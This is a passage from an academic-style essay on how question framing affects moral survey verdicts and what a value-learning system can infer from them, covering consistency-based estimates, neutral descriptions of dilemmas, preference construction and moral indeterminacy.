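A learner could instead count only the people whose verdict stays the same. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to do this even when each person sees just one framing. They make four assumptions:

1. The framing may change people's answers but doesn't change what they really prefer.
2. Chance decides who sees which framing.
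3. Anyone who would answer the same way under both framings really holds that view.
4. The framing pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

In the invented survey, the fourth assumption means that nobody approves of the act only when it "kills one". The 35% who approve of the killing description would therefore approve of the saving description too. The 30% who reject the saving description would also reject the other. The remaining 35% switch. Among the consistent people,

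approval = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.30) = 54%

This is close to the equally weighted 52.5%, but the two methods can differ by more. If 90% approve under one description and 60% under the other, the equal average is 75%, while approval among people who answer the same way under both is 60/70, or 86%. Goldin and Reck note that randomising a referendum's wording with equal probability pulls the vote towards one half in this way, which could defeat a proposal that needs a supermajority.

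The 54% describes only the consistent people. Approval in the whole population lies between 35%, if no switcher really approves, and 70%, if all of them do. Between those limits it is

0.35 + 0.35 × (share of switchers who really approve)

This is the formula for the weighted average, with w replaced by the share of switchers who really approve. Given the four assumptions, choosing a weight for the saving description therefore amounts to guessing that share. Using equal weights means assuming that half of the switchers really approve. A majority of the population approves only if at least about 43% of the switchers do.

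The estimate depends heavily on the fourth assumption. Some people may violate it because they distrust flattering language and approve only when the description is blunt. If 20% of the population are like this, then only 15% approve under both descriptions and 10% under neither, so approval among people who answer consistently is 60%. If nothing limits the number of such people, population approval could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Careless people who answer at random also pull the estimate for consistent people towards 50%, because they add equally to the apparent approvers and the apparent disapprovers.

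### What to assume about the switchers

One position is that a learner should not count people whose verdict depends on the wording as having a view on the act, which makes 54% the final answer. If they should be counted, the simplest assumption is that they approve at the same rate as everyone else, so 54% is also the figure for the whole population.

Goldin and Reck's own data show why that may be wrong. They studied a company that changed its pension plan so that new employees were enrolled unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1% before the change and 85.9% after it. Among the 63.2% of employees whom the default didn't affect, 77.7% preferred to enrol. But groups with a larger share of these employees also had a stronger preference for enrolment, which suggests that the employees who followed the default were less keen to enrol.

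| Assumption about the switchers | Switchers who prefer to enrol | All employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Same as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Employees override the default only when enough is at stake for them | 56.1% | 69.2% |
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |

The first three assumptions all imply that most employees want to enrol, so the company doesn't need to choose between them. But in the invented survey, only 54% of consistent respondents approve, and if 40% of the switchers really approve, approval in the whole population is 49%.

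Switchers probably also differ from consistent people on moral questions. Someone who believes that killing is never justified will reject the act under either description, and someone who only counts lives will accept it. Switchers are likely to find both considerations persuasive. Leaving them out lets people with firm views decide the outcome, and those people may not be wiser.

The method also doesn't specify which framings to use. Suppose a more graphic account of the death lowers approval from 35% to 15%, while approval under the saving description stays at 70%. Approval among consistent respondents falls from 54% to 33%, because 20% of the population now switch between descriptions instead of approving under both. Whoever chooses the descriptions can therefore influence who counts as consistent. A bias that both descriptions share would also violate the third assumption without making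 anyone switch.

We can learn something about the switchers by making some of them consistent. Goldin and Reck suggest randomising a condition, such as time pressure, that changes people's susceptibility to the framing but not their preferences. Suppose that with extra time, approval is 65% under the saving description and 40% under the killing description. The share of consistent people rises from 65% to 75%, and the share who approve under both descriptions rises from 35% to 40%. So half of the newly consistent people approve. If the remaining switchers resemble them, approval in the population is 52.5%.

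Giving people extra time is a questionable way to make moral questions easier, because they may use it to think of new reasons and change their minds. A shorter text with the same facts might be better, since it does not invite people to reconsider their principles. Even then, the result covers only people who became consistent when the question was made easier, and those whose verdicts still change with the framing may be the most evenly torn.

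## Whether a moral dilemma has a neutral description

Instead of averaging over framings, a researcher could look for one canonical description and count only the verdicts that people give when they read it. In the invented survey, nobody would have to choose between 70% and 35% if some third wording presented the act as it really is. People who hope for such a wording may have any of these claims in mind:

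1. Some description of the case contains no evaluative words.
2. Some description favours no verdict.
3. Some description deserves authority, so that only verdicts given under it should count.

A description can contain no evaluative words and still favour a verdict. In the trolley case, "The act leads to one death" favours disapproval because it leaves out the five survivors. A description that favours no verdict can still lack authority. "Someone does something that affects six people" is neutral, but nobody should treat answers to it as verdicts on the trolley case. A description can also have authority without being neutral, as when a court finds that a killing was murder.

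Everyday conflicts are harder to describe neutrally than trolley cases. In *The Power of Example*, O'Neill (1986) mentions a family member who goes along with a heavy burden, which one observer might see as devotion and another as exploitation. Suppose Ana looks after her father five evenings a week while her brother visits once a month, and a researcher asks whether the brother is doing wrong.

### Words that describe and evaluate

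Philosophers call words such as "right" and "bad" thin, and words such as "cruel", "tactful" and "selfish" thick, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains. Thick words both evaluate something and describe it in some detail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives "murder" as an example, since someone who calls a killing murder seems to condemn it as well as describe it. If the survey used the phrase "murders one" for the act, asking whether the act is permissible would come close to asking whether a wrongful killing is wrong. The word "exploits" would cause the same problem in the case of Ana's brother.

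In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham complained that most names for motives carry approval or disapproval. "Piety" sounds good and "avarice" sounds bad, so a writer who says that piety led to a bad act appears to contradict himself. Bentham could often avoid this by joining two ordinary words, such as "pecuniary interest" for avarice and "sexual desire" for lust. His *A Table of the Springs of Action* lists motives that had no neutral one-word name, including the love of money and the love of ease.

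The philosopher R. M. Hare also thought that neutral equivalents of thick words are rare but possible. John McDowell disagreed, arguing that an outsider who didn't understand why people value chastity couldn't predict which new acts they would call "chaste", so no purely descriptive phrase picks out the same acts. If he is right, "exploits" may have no neutral synonym.

A survey doesn't need a synonym, though, because it can state how many hours each sibling spends with their father, what each has promised and who pays for what, and let respondents decide whether this is exploitation. Respondents, unlike McDowell's outsider, understand the point of the word. If Ana says that her brother exploits her, the survey can report this as her opinion. So a survey can usually describe a dilemma without evaluative words, and this is usually better because a thick word in the question supplies part of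 the answer.

### The case against a description that favours no verdict

The argument against this kind of neutrality has three premises:

1. Every description selects some of the truths about a case and leaves out others.
2. The selection affects what readers notice.
3. What readers notice affects their verdicts.

The conclusion is that every description favours some verdict.

The premise about selection is secure. O'Neill points out that a situation has many true descriptions and that no algorithm picks the relevant one. Anscombe had already raised this problem in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) against Kant, who tested an act by asking whether its principle could be a law for everyone. She called the test useless without some rule about which descriptions of an act are relevant. For instance, someone who lies to protect a refugee could describe the principle as "lie when it helps" or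 "lie to save a life from persecution", and might be willing to make only the second a universal law. She made the same complaint about Mill, who did not notice that acts of murder and theft can also be described in other ways.

Describing a dilemma by its basic facts still involves selection, because facts are basic only relative to a description. In Anscombe's example, a customer owes her grocer money because she ordered potatoes, he supplied them and he sent a bill. But "he supplied them" rests on further facts, such as that he had potatoes carted to her house and left there. In unusual circumstances, she could also owe nothing even though all of these facts hold. "Ana looks after her father" also rests on further facts, about cooking, washing and sitting up at night, and neutrality doesn't require any particular level of detail.

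The other two premises are often true but not always. Leaving out the colour of the trolley probably changes nothing, and some verdicts are so lopsided that a change of emphasis barely affects them. Choices about what to include can also favour opposite verdicts and cancel out. The argument therefore shows only that many descriptions favour a verdict, but a researcher can't identify the neutral ones just by reading them.

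A deeper problem is that "favours no verdict" is hard to define. Saying that "kills one" lowers approval requires a baseline level of approval, but nobody can judge a case without some description of it. An even split between approval and disapproval can't be the baseline, because a description that led half its readers to approve of torturing a person for fun would be badly slanted. As in the statistical models of wording, the baseline has to come from outside the data.

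### Kahneman's claim

Kahneman's suggestion that moral intuitions are about descriptions goes further than this argument. He writes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that in some instances "there is no underlying preference that is masked or distorted by the frame". The lecture notes *Framing Effects and Mikhail’s Linguistic Analogy (optional)* point out that he makes this claim about two cases, the Asian disease problem and an example about taxes from the economist Thomas Schelling.

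A tax system can give families with children an exemption or charge childless families a surcharge. Most people reject giving the rich a larger exemption than the poor. They also reject charging the childless poor as large a surcharge as the childless rich. But both questions are about the same difference between tax bills, as these invented figures show:

| Family | Tax without children | Tax with one child | Difference |
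| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Rich | $30,000 | $29,000 | $1,000 |

No tax system can satisfy someone who gives both answers, because they want the difference for the rich to be no larger than the difference for the poor and also want it to be larger.

The table avoids that framing because it mentions neither an exemption nor a surcharge. But it may not lead to a better verdict, because the intuition behind both answers, that policy should favour the poor, doesn't determine which difference should be larger. On Kahneman's view, people who see only the four tax bills have no moral intuition about the difference, so there is none for the wording to distort.

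This is a plausible account of the tax example because one simple rule explains both answers. The lecture notes are right that framing effects alone don't establish such a strong conclusion, and *Framing Effects* finds the evidence about moral judgment insufficient either way. People could also contradict themselves by applying a real view badly. Even if Kahneman is right about taxes, people may still have views about cases on which nearly everyone agrees under every wording tested.

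### Candidates for a canonical description

A bare list of facts for the trolley case might read: "Five people are on one track. One person is on another. The agent moves a switch. One person dies. Five people live." This list emphasizes the numbers but omits what would have happened if the agent had not moved the switch and whether the agent had any alternative.

Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, gave 334 psychology students three dilemmas, including the footbridge case. Half read the usual story, and half read only a question that named the act and its purpose. The two groups did not differ detectably in how appropriate they judged the act, but those who read the story were about half a point more willing, on a six-point scale, to say they would do it. Readers of the story were told that the act was the only way to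 save the five and that it would work, and they found both claims more plausible than the other group did. Statistically, this difference in plausibility accounted for about a sixth of the effect on willingness. A bare question may therefore be adequate for judgments of permissibility and still leave people with different ideas of what would happen if they acted.

Describing the outcomes as certain doesn't fully solve this. In an experiment reported in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, participants read that the outcomes "will" happen but mostly put their probability below 100%. Their estimates correlated with their choices. They were also more confident that killing one person would save the five when the killing was impersonal, as with a switch, than when it was personal. Someone who thinks that pushing a man has only a 50% chance of working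 is judging an act that saves 2.5 people on average, even if the outcome is described as certain.

A bare list of facts about Ana's family could include the twenty hours a week she spends with her father and the three hours a month her brother does. This draws attention to the imbalance but leaves out whether Ana wants help or lives rent-free in her father's house. Readers will guess at these details, and those who have cared for a parent will probably guess differently from those who haven't.

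Tables give every row similar visual weight, regardless of importance. A table with "five alive, one dead" for acting and "one alive, five dead" for not acting also doesn't show that the agent causes the death in one case and fails to prevent deaths in the other. Pictures, by contrast, tend to add details. A text can leave the victim's sex and age open, but an artist has to draw somebody, as the Moral Machine's designers did. A drawing of a tired woman beside a smiling man would fill gaps in Ana's story with details nobody has checked.

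Stating both the lives saved and the lives lost corrects the obvious omission in each half of the invented survey. *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions* (Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 299 people, who each read one trolley or footbridge dilemma. The usual text already said that acting would kill one workman and save five. The full text added that not acting would save the one and kill the five. With the usual text, 27% of people chose to save the five, compared with 83% with the full text. When the act was pushing someone, 10% chose it with the usual text and 77% with the full one.

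Kusev and colleagues call saving the five the rational choice and regard their version as free of the usual bias. But they also changed the answers. The usual version asked whether it was appropriate to act, yes or no, while the full version asked people to choose between "Sacrifice one workman in order to save five workmen" and "Sacrifice five workmen in order to save one workman". The second option describes standing by as a sacrifice, so people who see a moral difference between killing and letting die had no answer that fit their view. The experiment can't show how much of the shift came from the extra facts and how much from this wording. It does show that a description can include all the outcomes and still favour one answer.

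Completeness is also harder to define in Ana's case. The trolley problem involves six lives, but Ana may have lost sleep, a promotion or a friendship because of her brother's absence, and being away may have let him keep a job that pays for their father's medicine. Whoever describes her case has to decide when to stop listing such effects.

An account that all the parties accept gives each of them a chance to object to omissions, but it tends to leave out whatever they dispute. If Ana says that her brother promised to take over at weekends and he denies it, the agreed account may not mention a promise, although that could be the most important fact. Agreement can also come from pressure. Ana may accept that she "helps out" because her family has always put it that way, and O'Neill warns that a shared view of a situation may only reflect a shared culture or ideology. It would be better to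 include the disputed claims and say who disputes them. In the trolley case, representatives of the five and of the one would easily agree on the numbers but might argue about whether to write "kills".

The remaining candidate is the description that a respondent endorses after seeing the alternatives. Seeing the alternatives reduces omissions and makes the contrast between descriptions easier to notice, which is useful if the contrast matters. Kahneman told Voorhoeve in an interview that people set different punishments for business fraud when they judged it alone and when they compared it with bodily injury. Alone, a shocking fraud stood out from other frauds, but the comparison reminded people that injury is generally worse. Kahneman thinks such comparisons give people a better chance of being consistent. He also warns that people usually meet moral problems one at a time, so they may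 not recognise the importance of a distinction that is obvious side by side.

Respondents may favour whichever description suits their verdict, as they may when choosing weights, and different people may endorse different descriptions. Comparison doesn't always produce an answer either. The Experimental Philosophy Blog gives the example of moral luck. Many people think that an agent who causes no harm deserves little blame, that another who does the same thing but causes harm deserves a lot, and that the outcome alone can't make a difference. Each belief may be stable, so considering them together reveals the conflict but doesn't resolve it.

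### Selecting facts without slanting them

A good summary of a patient's illness leaves out nearly everything about the patient, but it is biased only if it omits something that bears on the diagnosis. In passages quoted in *Modern Moral Philosophy and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (2004), the philosopher Barbara Herman makes a similar point about ethics, arguing that moral agents learn rules that guide them to notice and describe the morally relevant features of their circumstances.

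Selecting which facts to include in a description doesn't always distort a verdict, and can improve it by drawing attention to a relevant fact. This point is less helpful to a value learner, because the rules for deciding which facts are relevant are part of the moral outlook it is trying to discover. For example, people who disagree about whether killing is worse than letting die will also disagree about whether a summary should mention the difference.

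Still, some descriptions are plainly worse than others. "Kills one person and saves five" is better than either half alone, even if nobody can say whether it is neutral. A researcher can test a description by adding a true statement to it and checking whether verdicts change. If they do, and people on both sides agree that the added fact matters, the original description was inadequate. If they do, but everyone agrees that the fact is irrelevant, the addition is a nuisance and should be removed. This test can eliminate bad descriptions, but it will often leave several acceptable ones that produce different verdicts.

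### Authority from a procedure

When several acceptable descriptions remain, the choice between them could get its authority from how people made it. O'Neill, drawing on Kant, offers strategies for judging a situation where no algorithm exists, such as listening to the other person's reasons and trying to think from everyone else's standpoint. A survey researcher could turn these into a procedure:

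1. Before anyone collects verdicts, people on each side of the issue write a description.
2. Each side adds any true and relevant statement that the other has left out, and the text marks disputed claims as disputed.
3. An editor replaces evaluative words with the facts behind them, or attributes them to whoever holds that opinion.
4. New readers say what they assumed about the case, and the panel adds facts where their assumptions differ.
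5. The panel fixes the text, and everyone who later judges the case reads it.

The result would have authority for roughly the same reasons a fair trial does. Those who dislike the verdict would have had a chance to correct the account, and nobody would have chosen the wording after seeing which verdict it produced. This wouldn't make the text neutral or the verdict correct. People who agree on a description can also disagree about what to do, as O'Neill notes. They can agree that Ana's situation is exploitation and still disagree about whether anyone should intervene.

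According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *From Principles to Practice*, O'Neill's later essays treat reading a situation as a task for spectators, whereas agents have to decide what to do next. The reviewer replies that agents can imagine their own possible acts as part of the situation. The procedure for a system that gives advice should therefore describe both what has already happened and the options still open to Ana and her brother.

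Experiments can partly settle whether such a procedure works. Kahneman doubts that reflection leads everyone to one coherent set of moral views, because the result depends on rhetoric and on the intuitions people start from. A researcher could test the procedure by giving five panels "saves five" as a first draft and five others "kills one", then asking 200 new people per finished text to judge the case. If the average gap in approval between the two sets of texts falls from the original 35 points to 5, the procedure has removed six-sevenths of the dependence on the starting point. From sampling error alone, that gap would have a standard error of about 2 points, and approval under individual texts would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points.

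Panels with the same background could converge and still share a blind spot, so the panels should differ in culture and moral outlook. Some drafts should contain planted faults, such as a missing death or a misleading verb, to test how many the panels catch. Contrast pairs, which differ in something that nearly everyone thinks matters, can show whether the panels have edited out moral content. Before they learn the verdict, people on each side should say whether they accept the text. If the gap between the two sets of panels stays near 35 points, the procedure has only transferred the choice of framing to whoever writes the first draft.

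## Whether remaining frame dependence is error or moral indeterminacy

Suppose a researcher has balanced the answer formats, estimated the effects of order and wording, and rewritten the slanted descriptions, but verdicts on an act still change with the framing. This leftover variation is residual frame dependence. There are four ways to read it:

- **Error.** Each respondent has a definite stance on the act, and the framing pushes some answers away from it.
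- **Construction.** Respondents have no stance on the act until someone asks, and then work out a verdict from whatever the question brings to mind.
- **Vague stance.** Respondents have a stance, but it is incomplete. It settles the clear cases and leaves others open.
- **Moral indeterminacy.** Whether the act is permissible has no determinate answer, whatever people think about it.

Error, construction and vague stance are psychological claims, whereas moral indeterminacy is a metaethical claim, one about the nature of morality itself. The two kinds of claim are largely independent, since whether a person has a firm view on a question doesn't determine whether the question has an answer.

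### Judgments made on demand

Psychologists and economists have argued about how people construct preferences mostly when studying consumer choices. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people can't know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. Someone who cares about saving lives and about not killing may never have had to weigh one against the other before answering a survey question about a trolley problem.

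McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, develop a related theory with three premises. Judging an act means putting it in a category, such as "morally right" or "morally wrong". People do this with the same mental processes they use for any other category. They also do it while pursuing some goal, which makes the result sensitive to context. The paper compares moral categories to, for example, "things to pack into a suitcase", a category people form only when they need it. Frequent travellers form it more easily through practice. Similarly, someone who has often classed hitting people as wrong will do so reliably and without effort. They then seem to be applying a fixed rule, but according to MJAC no such rule produces the verdict.

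MJAC explains order effects by priming, in which one case makes certain features of the next more noticeable. In an experiment that McHugh and colleagues describe, people were quicker to confirm that basketballs float after reading about a basketball used when a boat sank than after reading about a well-worn one. Presumably they all already knew that basketballs float, but only the first sentence made it relevant. McHugh and colleagues therefore treat context effects as a signal of how complex moral judgment is, rather than as noise that hides a stable category.

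If MJAC is right, a learner should record the context along with the verdict. In one of McHugh and colleagues' examples, a professor regards copying as a typical wrong while marking essays, but at other times cares more about colleagues' insecure contracts and hardly thinks about students' shortcuts. Averaging over both contexts might produce a view the professor never holds. But context can affect how people judge without reflecting what they value. Another of their examples is a sports fan who calls a foul cheating only when the other team commits it. Knowing which team the fan supports helps predict the verdict very well, but few fans would defend that distinction as a moral principle.

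McHugh and colleagues call the parallels with other kinds of categorisation suggestive but not conclusive. The theory also explains a person's verdicts by their whole learning history, which nobody can observe, so it can fit many patterns after the fact. It does make some testable predictions. For example, a verdict that all of a person's social groups share should be harder to change than one on which the groups disagree.

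Simonson defends stable preferences in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*. He accepts that context influences choices, but argues that much of the evidence for preference construction reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute values and trade-offs. In a later reply to critics, *Regarding inherent preferences*, he argues that how much someone will like chili peppers is largely determined before they first taste one, even if context masks that preference. *Preference construction and preference stability* objects that this notion of an inherent preference is unclear, and that theories of preference construction already allow for stable preferences.

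Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, try to combine the two positions. They point out that many context effects depend on stable preferences, since losses can't loom larger than gains for someone who doesn't experience them as losses and gains. Similarly, it is hard to see why "kills one" would lower approval if respondents didn't already object to killing. One model they discuss, from Tversky and Simonson, is

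V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S)

Here v(x) is the stable value of option x, g(x, S) is the value x gets from the context S, and θ is the weight on context. An analyst can move a constant from one term to the other without changing the predictions, as with the division of the 1.47 gap into moral difference and wording bias. Kivetz and colleagues acknowledge that it is currently hard to test whether a particular choice came from inherent or constructed preferences.

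A mixture seems the most plausible account of moral verdicts too: people have stable concerns but weigh them partly on the spot. If so, the learner might do better to ask about the concerns first. Carlson and Bond (2006) propose something similar for consumer choices. Before choosing a backpack, people see a list of materials it might be made of, which prompts reactions such as "I like nylon" and is meant to make the choice less dependent on context. A moral survey could ask about breaking promises or using people as a means before presenting the dilemma, although these questions could also influence the verdict.

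### From unstable verdicts to unsettled questions

Moral indeterminacy is easiest to understand when everyone knows the facts. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) imagines someone who said something at a party about voting for Mary and later finds that Fred has much better policies. The speaker remembers the exact words, but they were ambiguous, and the speaker was neither clearly sober enough to promise nor clearly too drunk. If the duty to vote for Mary depends on having promised, it may be indeterminate whether the duty exists. Williams also describes someone who must take a bag of goods to either an arts charity or a homeless charity. It may be clear how much good each gift would do, but there may be no fact about how much art is worth a night of shelter.

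It is tempting to infer indeterminacy from survey data:

1. Verdicts on the act still vary with framing after researchers have modelled the known effects.
2. So it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible.

Frame dependence doesn't imply indeterminacy. People's guesses about the number of coins in a jar may depend on whether someone has just mentioned a high or a low number, but the jar still contains a definite number. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and moral vagueness*, makes a similar point about uncertainty. He doesn't know how much cash is in his wallet, but he is confident that the amount isn't vague. In his view, an indeterminate question is one that no inquiry could resolve.

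The argument needs a further premise that connects verdicts to moral truth. One candidate is that an act is permissible only if people's verdicts, suitably corrected, settle that it is. Unsettled verdicts would then imply an unsettled question, but this premise is a controversial metaethical theory that no survey can support. Another candidate is that no possible investigation could settle the matter, but a survey can show only that the methods used so far have failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* notes that a snake's tail can be located by following the body down from the rib cage, even though the question of where the tail begins sounds unanswerable.

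Remaining frame dependence may still be weak evidence of moral indeterminacy. People who must give a verdict on a borderline case have nothing to guide them, so irrelevant factors such as order can easily sway them. Suppose 10% of hard cases are indeterminate, and residual frame dependence appears in 90% of those and in 50% of the determinate ones. Observing frame dependence then raises the probability that a case is indeterminate from 10% to only about 17%.

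Philosophers also disagree about what indeterminacy is. Gamester discusses a case from Miriam Schoenfield, in which Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for 30 seconds. According to epistemicism, which *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* defends, there is an exact point at which looking away becomes wrong, but nobody can know where it is. On other theories, the statement "Darryl may look away for 30 seconds" is neither true nor false, or is partly true. Some philosophers deny that moral questions are ever indeterminate, while others doubt that any have determinate answers.

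A verdict can be determinate even when a morally relevant fact is indeterminate. Williams notes that a moral theory could include a rule that a borderline promise never outweighs other considerations. When a word such as "promise" doesn't clearly apply to a case, a learner should check whether the verdict depends on that word before giving up on the case.

### Verdicts that hold under every framing

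A learner can keep whatever all the framings support without deciding which reading is correct. One version of this idea comes from supervaluationism, a theory of vague words. A word such as "child" can be made precise in many ways, for instance by choosing different age cutoffs. On this theory, a statement containing the word is true if it is true under every admissible way of making the word precise, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither.

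The corresponding rule for moral verdicts is that a verdict is determinate if it holds under every admissible framing. Suppose people judge that Darryl may look away for up to 20 seconds under one description and up to 45 under another. Then 10 seconds is determinately permissible, 60 is determinately impermissible, and 30 is unsettled. "There is a longest permissible time" is also determinate, because it holds under both descriptions, even though no particular time is the longest under both. Critics of supervaluationism object to results like this, in which it is true that a sharp threshold exists but not true of any particular time that it is the threshold.

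The analogy is also imperfect because a way of making "child" precise is a possible meaning of the word, while a framing influences people's answers. If people reach the same verdict under every framing, their stance is stable, but the verdict may still be false. The researcher also has to decide which framings are admissible, and that boundary may itself be vague.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a comparable rule for ranking options. They use the term "ancillary condition" for a feature of the situation that may affect a choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to evaluating the options. Let X be a set of options and d an ancillary condition, such as a framing. Then

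x P* y if the person never chooses y from any (X, d) in which x is also available

Under P*, x ranks above y only if no choice conflicts with that ranking. This relation can't be circular. Suppose a ranks above b, b above c, and c above a, and a person is offered all three. They can't choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that people choose something from every finite set, so the circle is impossible. They also prove that no rule that always respects people's choices can rank more pairs than this one. The rule doesn't depend on whether people have true preferences behind their choices, so it can be used under any of the psychological readings.

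The table applies both rules to made-up ratings that one person gives three acts, from −5 (clearly wrong) to +5 (clearly permissible). We assume that, under each framing, the person chooses the highest-rated act as the most acceptable.

| Act | Plain | Formal | Vivid | Comic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing a lunch date to drive an injured stranger to hospital | +4 | +3 | +4 | −1 |
| Reading a missing friend's diary to find her | +1 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
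| Telling a dying man that his imprisoned son is free | −1 | −2 | +1 | +2 |

If only the plain, formal and vivid framings count, the supervaluation rule makes the drive to hospital permissible and leaves unsettled whether the other two acts are. Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives a complete ranking, with the hospital first, the diary second and the lie last, because the ratings have that order under all three framings. A learner can therefore know which of two acts is worse without knowing whether either is permissible.

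Adding the comic framing reverses the order of all three acts and makes the rating for the hospital negative, so every verdict is unsettled and the ranking is empty. This would happen even if 999 other framings agreed with one another. Mistakes can also unsettle a verdict. If a person picks the wrong act by accident 2% of the time, the chance of at least one reversal across 50 framings is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The researcher should therefore apply the rule to choices estimated after allowing for response error, rather than to raw answers.

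Bernheim and Rangel let researchers exclude a situation if people misunderstand their options in it. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before crossing the road. They don't want to be run over, so their behaviour at the kerb is a poor guide to what they want. Researchers could exclude the comic framing on these grounds if a comprehension test showed that its readers thought the stranger was only pretending to be hurt, but not just because those readers gave an unusual verdict.

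Bernheim and Rangel see problems with two other remedies. Following the majority of framings fails because anyone can add variations, and because a rare condition may be the one in which people understand the question best. Letting people choose between their own conflicting choices only creates another choice situation, with its own ancillary conditions. Asking respondents which description they endorse has the same problem. A more modest approach is to label some framings as suspect and report the ranking both with and without them.

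### What each reading predicts

| Reading | New sets of framings | Comparing the descriptions | Near-ties | Agreement among people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error | Estimates converge | Final verdicts don't depend on which description came first | Most flips occur here | Reflects shared stances |
| Construction | Estimates depend on the set | Final verdicts depend on the starting point or procedure | Flips may occur far from any tie measured earlier | Reflects shared habits and contexts |
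| Vague stance | Estimates vary within a limited range | More people say they can't decide | Small improvements don't settle the choice | People agree that the case is borderline but split if they must choose |
| Moral indeterminacy | None | None | None | None |

The last row is empty because moral indeterminacy predicts nothing about verdicts without an assumption about how well people track moral truth. If careful thinkers do track it, indeterminacy predicts that they will increasingly decline to answer.

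Collecting more answers under the same framings can't show whether the remaining frame dependence is error or moral indeterminacy, but comparing separate sets of framings can help. If the dependence is error, and the errors balance out within each set, the sets' average judgments should approach the same value. The averages could also converge because the sets share a bias, so convergence doesn't prove that there is an underlying moral stance.

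All three psychological readings can explain why reflection usually makes people more consistent, so a better test is to randomise which description people see first, let them compare both, and then record a final verdict. If approval is 55% whichever description came first, the order did not affect the final verdicts. If it is 65% for those who started with "saves five" and 42% for those who started with "kills one", people may have constructed a view around the first description, although reluctance to change an answer could produce the same gap.

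Near-ties are consistent with both error and a vague moral stance. A researcher could distinguish the two by slightly improving one option. Suppose a person is balanced between two patients and makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 units. An improvement worth 0.1 units should raise the share of choices for that patient from 50% to 58%. If the person's stance is vague, they may remain just as undecided, because the improvement is small compared with the range of values their stance leaves open.

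Researchers have tested some of these predictions, though mostly for other purposes. Boerstler and colleagues found that choices between kidney patients were least stable near a tie, and language models likewise flip mostly near ties and in ambiguous everyday cases. This counts against an extreme form of construction in which people bring nothing to the question. In the same kidney research, people rarely changed their answers on pairs about which nearly everyone agreed, as MJAC would also predict. The evidence on reflection fits more than one reading, since people who judged equivalent cases again in *Fallible but improvable* resolved some of their inconsistencies and kept others. Tests of the starting point and of small improvements would best distinguish between these readings.

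### Acting without a settled verdict

A system may have to act before anyone knows which reading is right. For the act in the invented survey, with its 70% and 35% approval, the system's designer has five main options:

| Response | Result for the survey | Reading it suits | What it loses if the reading is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point estimate | 52.5% approve | Error | Presents a product of the questionnaire as people's view |
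| Interval | True approval is between 35% and 70% | Error of unknown size | Sends researchers looking for a figure that doesn't exist |
| Set of admissible values | Every figure from 35% to 70% is acceptable | Vague stance | Ignores evidence that some figures are more likely than others |
| Abstention | No verdict | Construction or moral indeterminacy | Gives up a verdict that more work could have found |
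| Referral | A person decides | Any, if the person has more information or authority | Replaces one framed verdict with another |

An interval and a set can contain the same numbers but support different decisions. With an interval, the system can judge some values more probable than others and calculate the probability of a mistake. If a wrong verdict is ten times as bad as consulting a person, the system should consult one whenever that probability exceeds 10%. With a set of admissible values, no single value is correct, so that probability is undefined.

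A system that uses a set of admissible values also has to keep track of its earlier choices. Suppose that, by that set, £100 for the homeless charity is neither better nor worse than £100 or £110 for the arts charity. The system could exchange £110 for the arts for £100 for the homeless, and later exchange that for £100 for the arts. Each exchange is acceptable, but together they leave the arts charity with £10 less, which is worse by every admissible value. To prevent this, the system can adopt one admissible value at the first exchange and keep using it.

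Abstaining isn't neutral if something happens anyway, so the designer has to choose a default. For example, a system that declines to advise on a runaway trolley leaves five people to die. Abstention can also end an inquiry too early. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as indeterminate.

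Referral works best when the person consulted can find out something the system can't, such as what the victim wanted. If people construct their verdicts, the text the system sends them will influence the answer, so it should include all the competing descriptions. If the question is indeterminate, the person can't discover the answer but may have the authority to choose one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view, on which a judge may be no better than anyone else at saying whether a borderline case is drunk driving, but better at saying whether the law should count it as such, because the judge knows more about what the legislators intended. The encyclopedia also suggests deciding borderline crimes by a lottery, weighted by how close each is to a clear crime, which would stop irrelevant factors from swaying the verdict. A lottery would do the same for borderline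 moral cases, but if the error reading is correct, it would sometimes overrule a verdict that people really hold.
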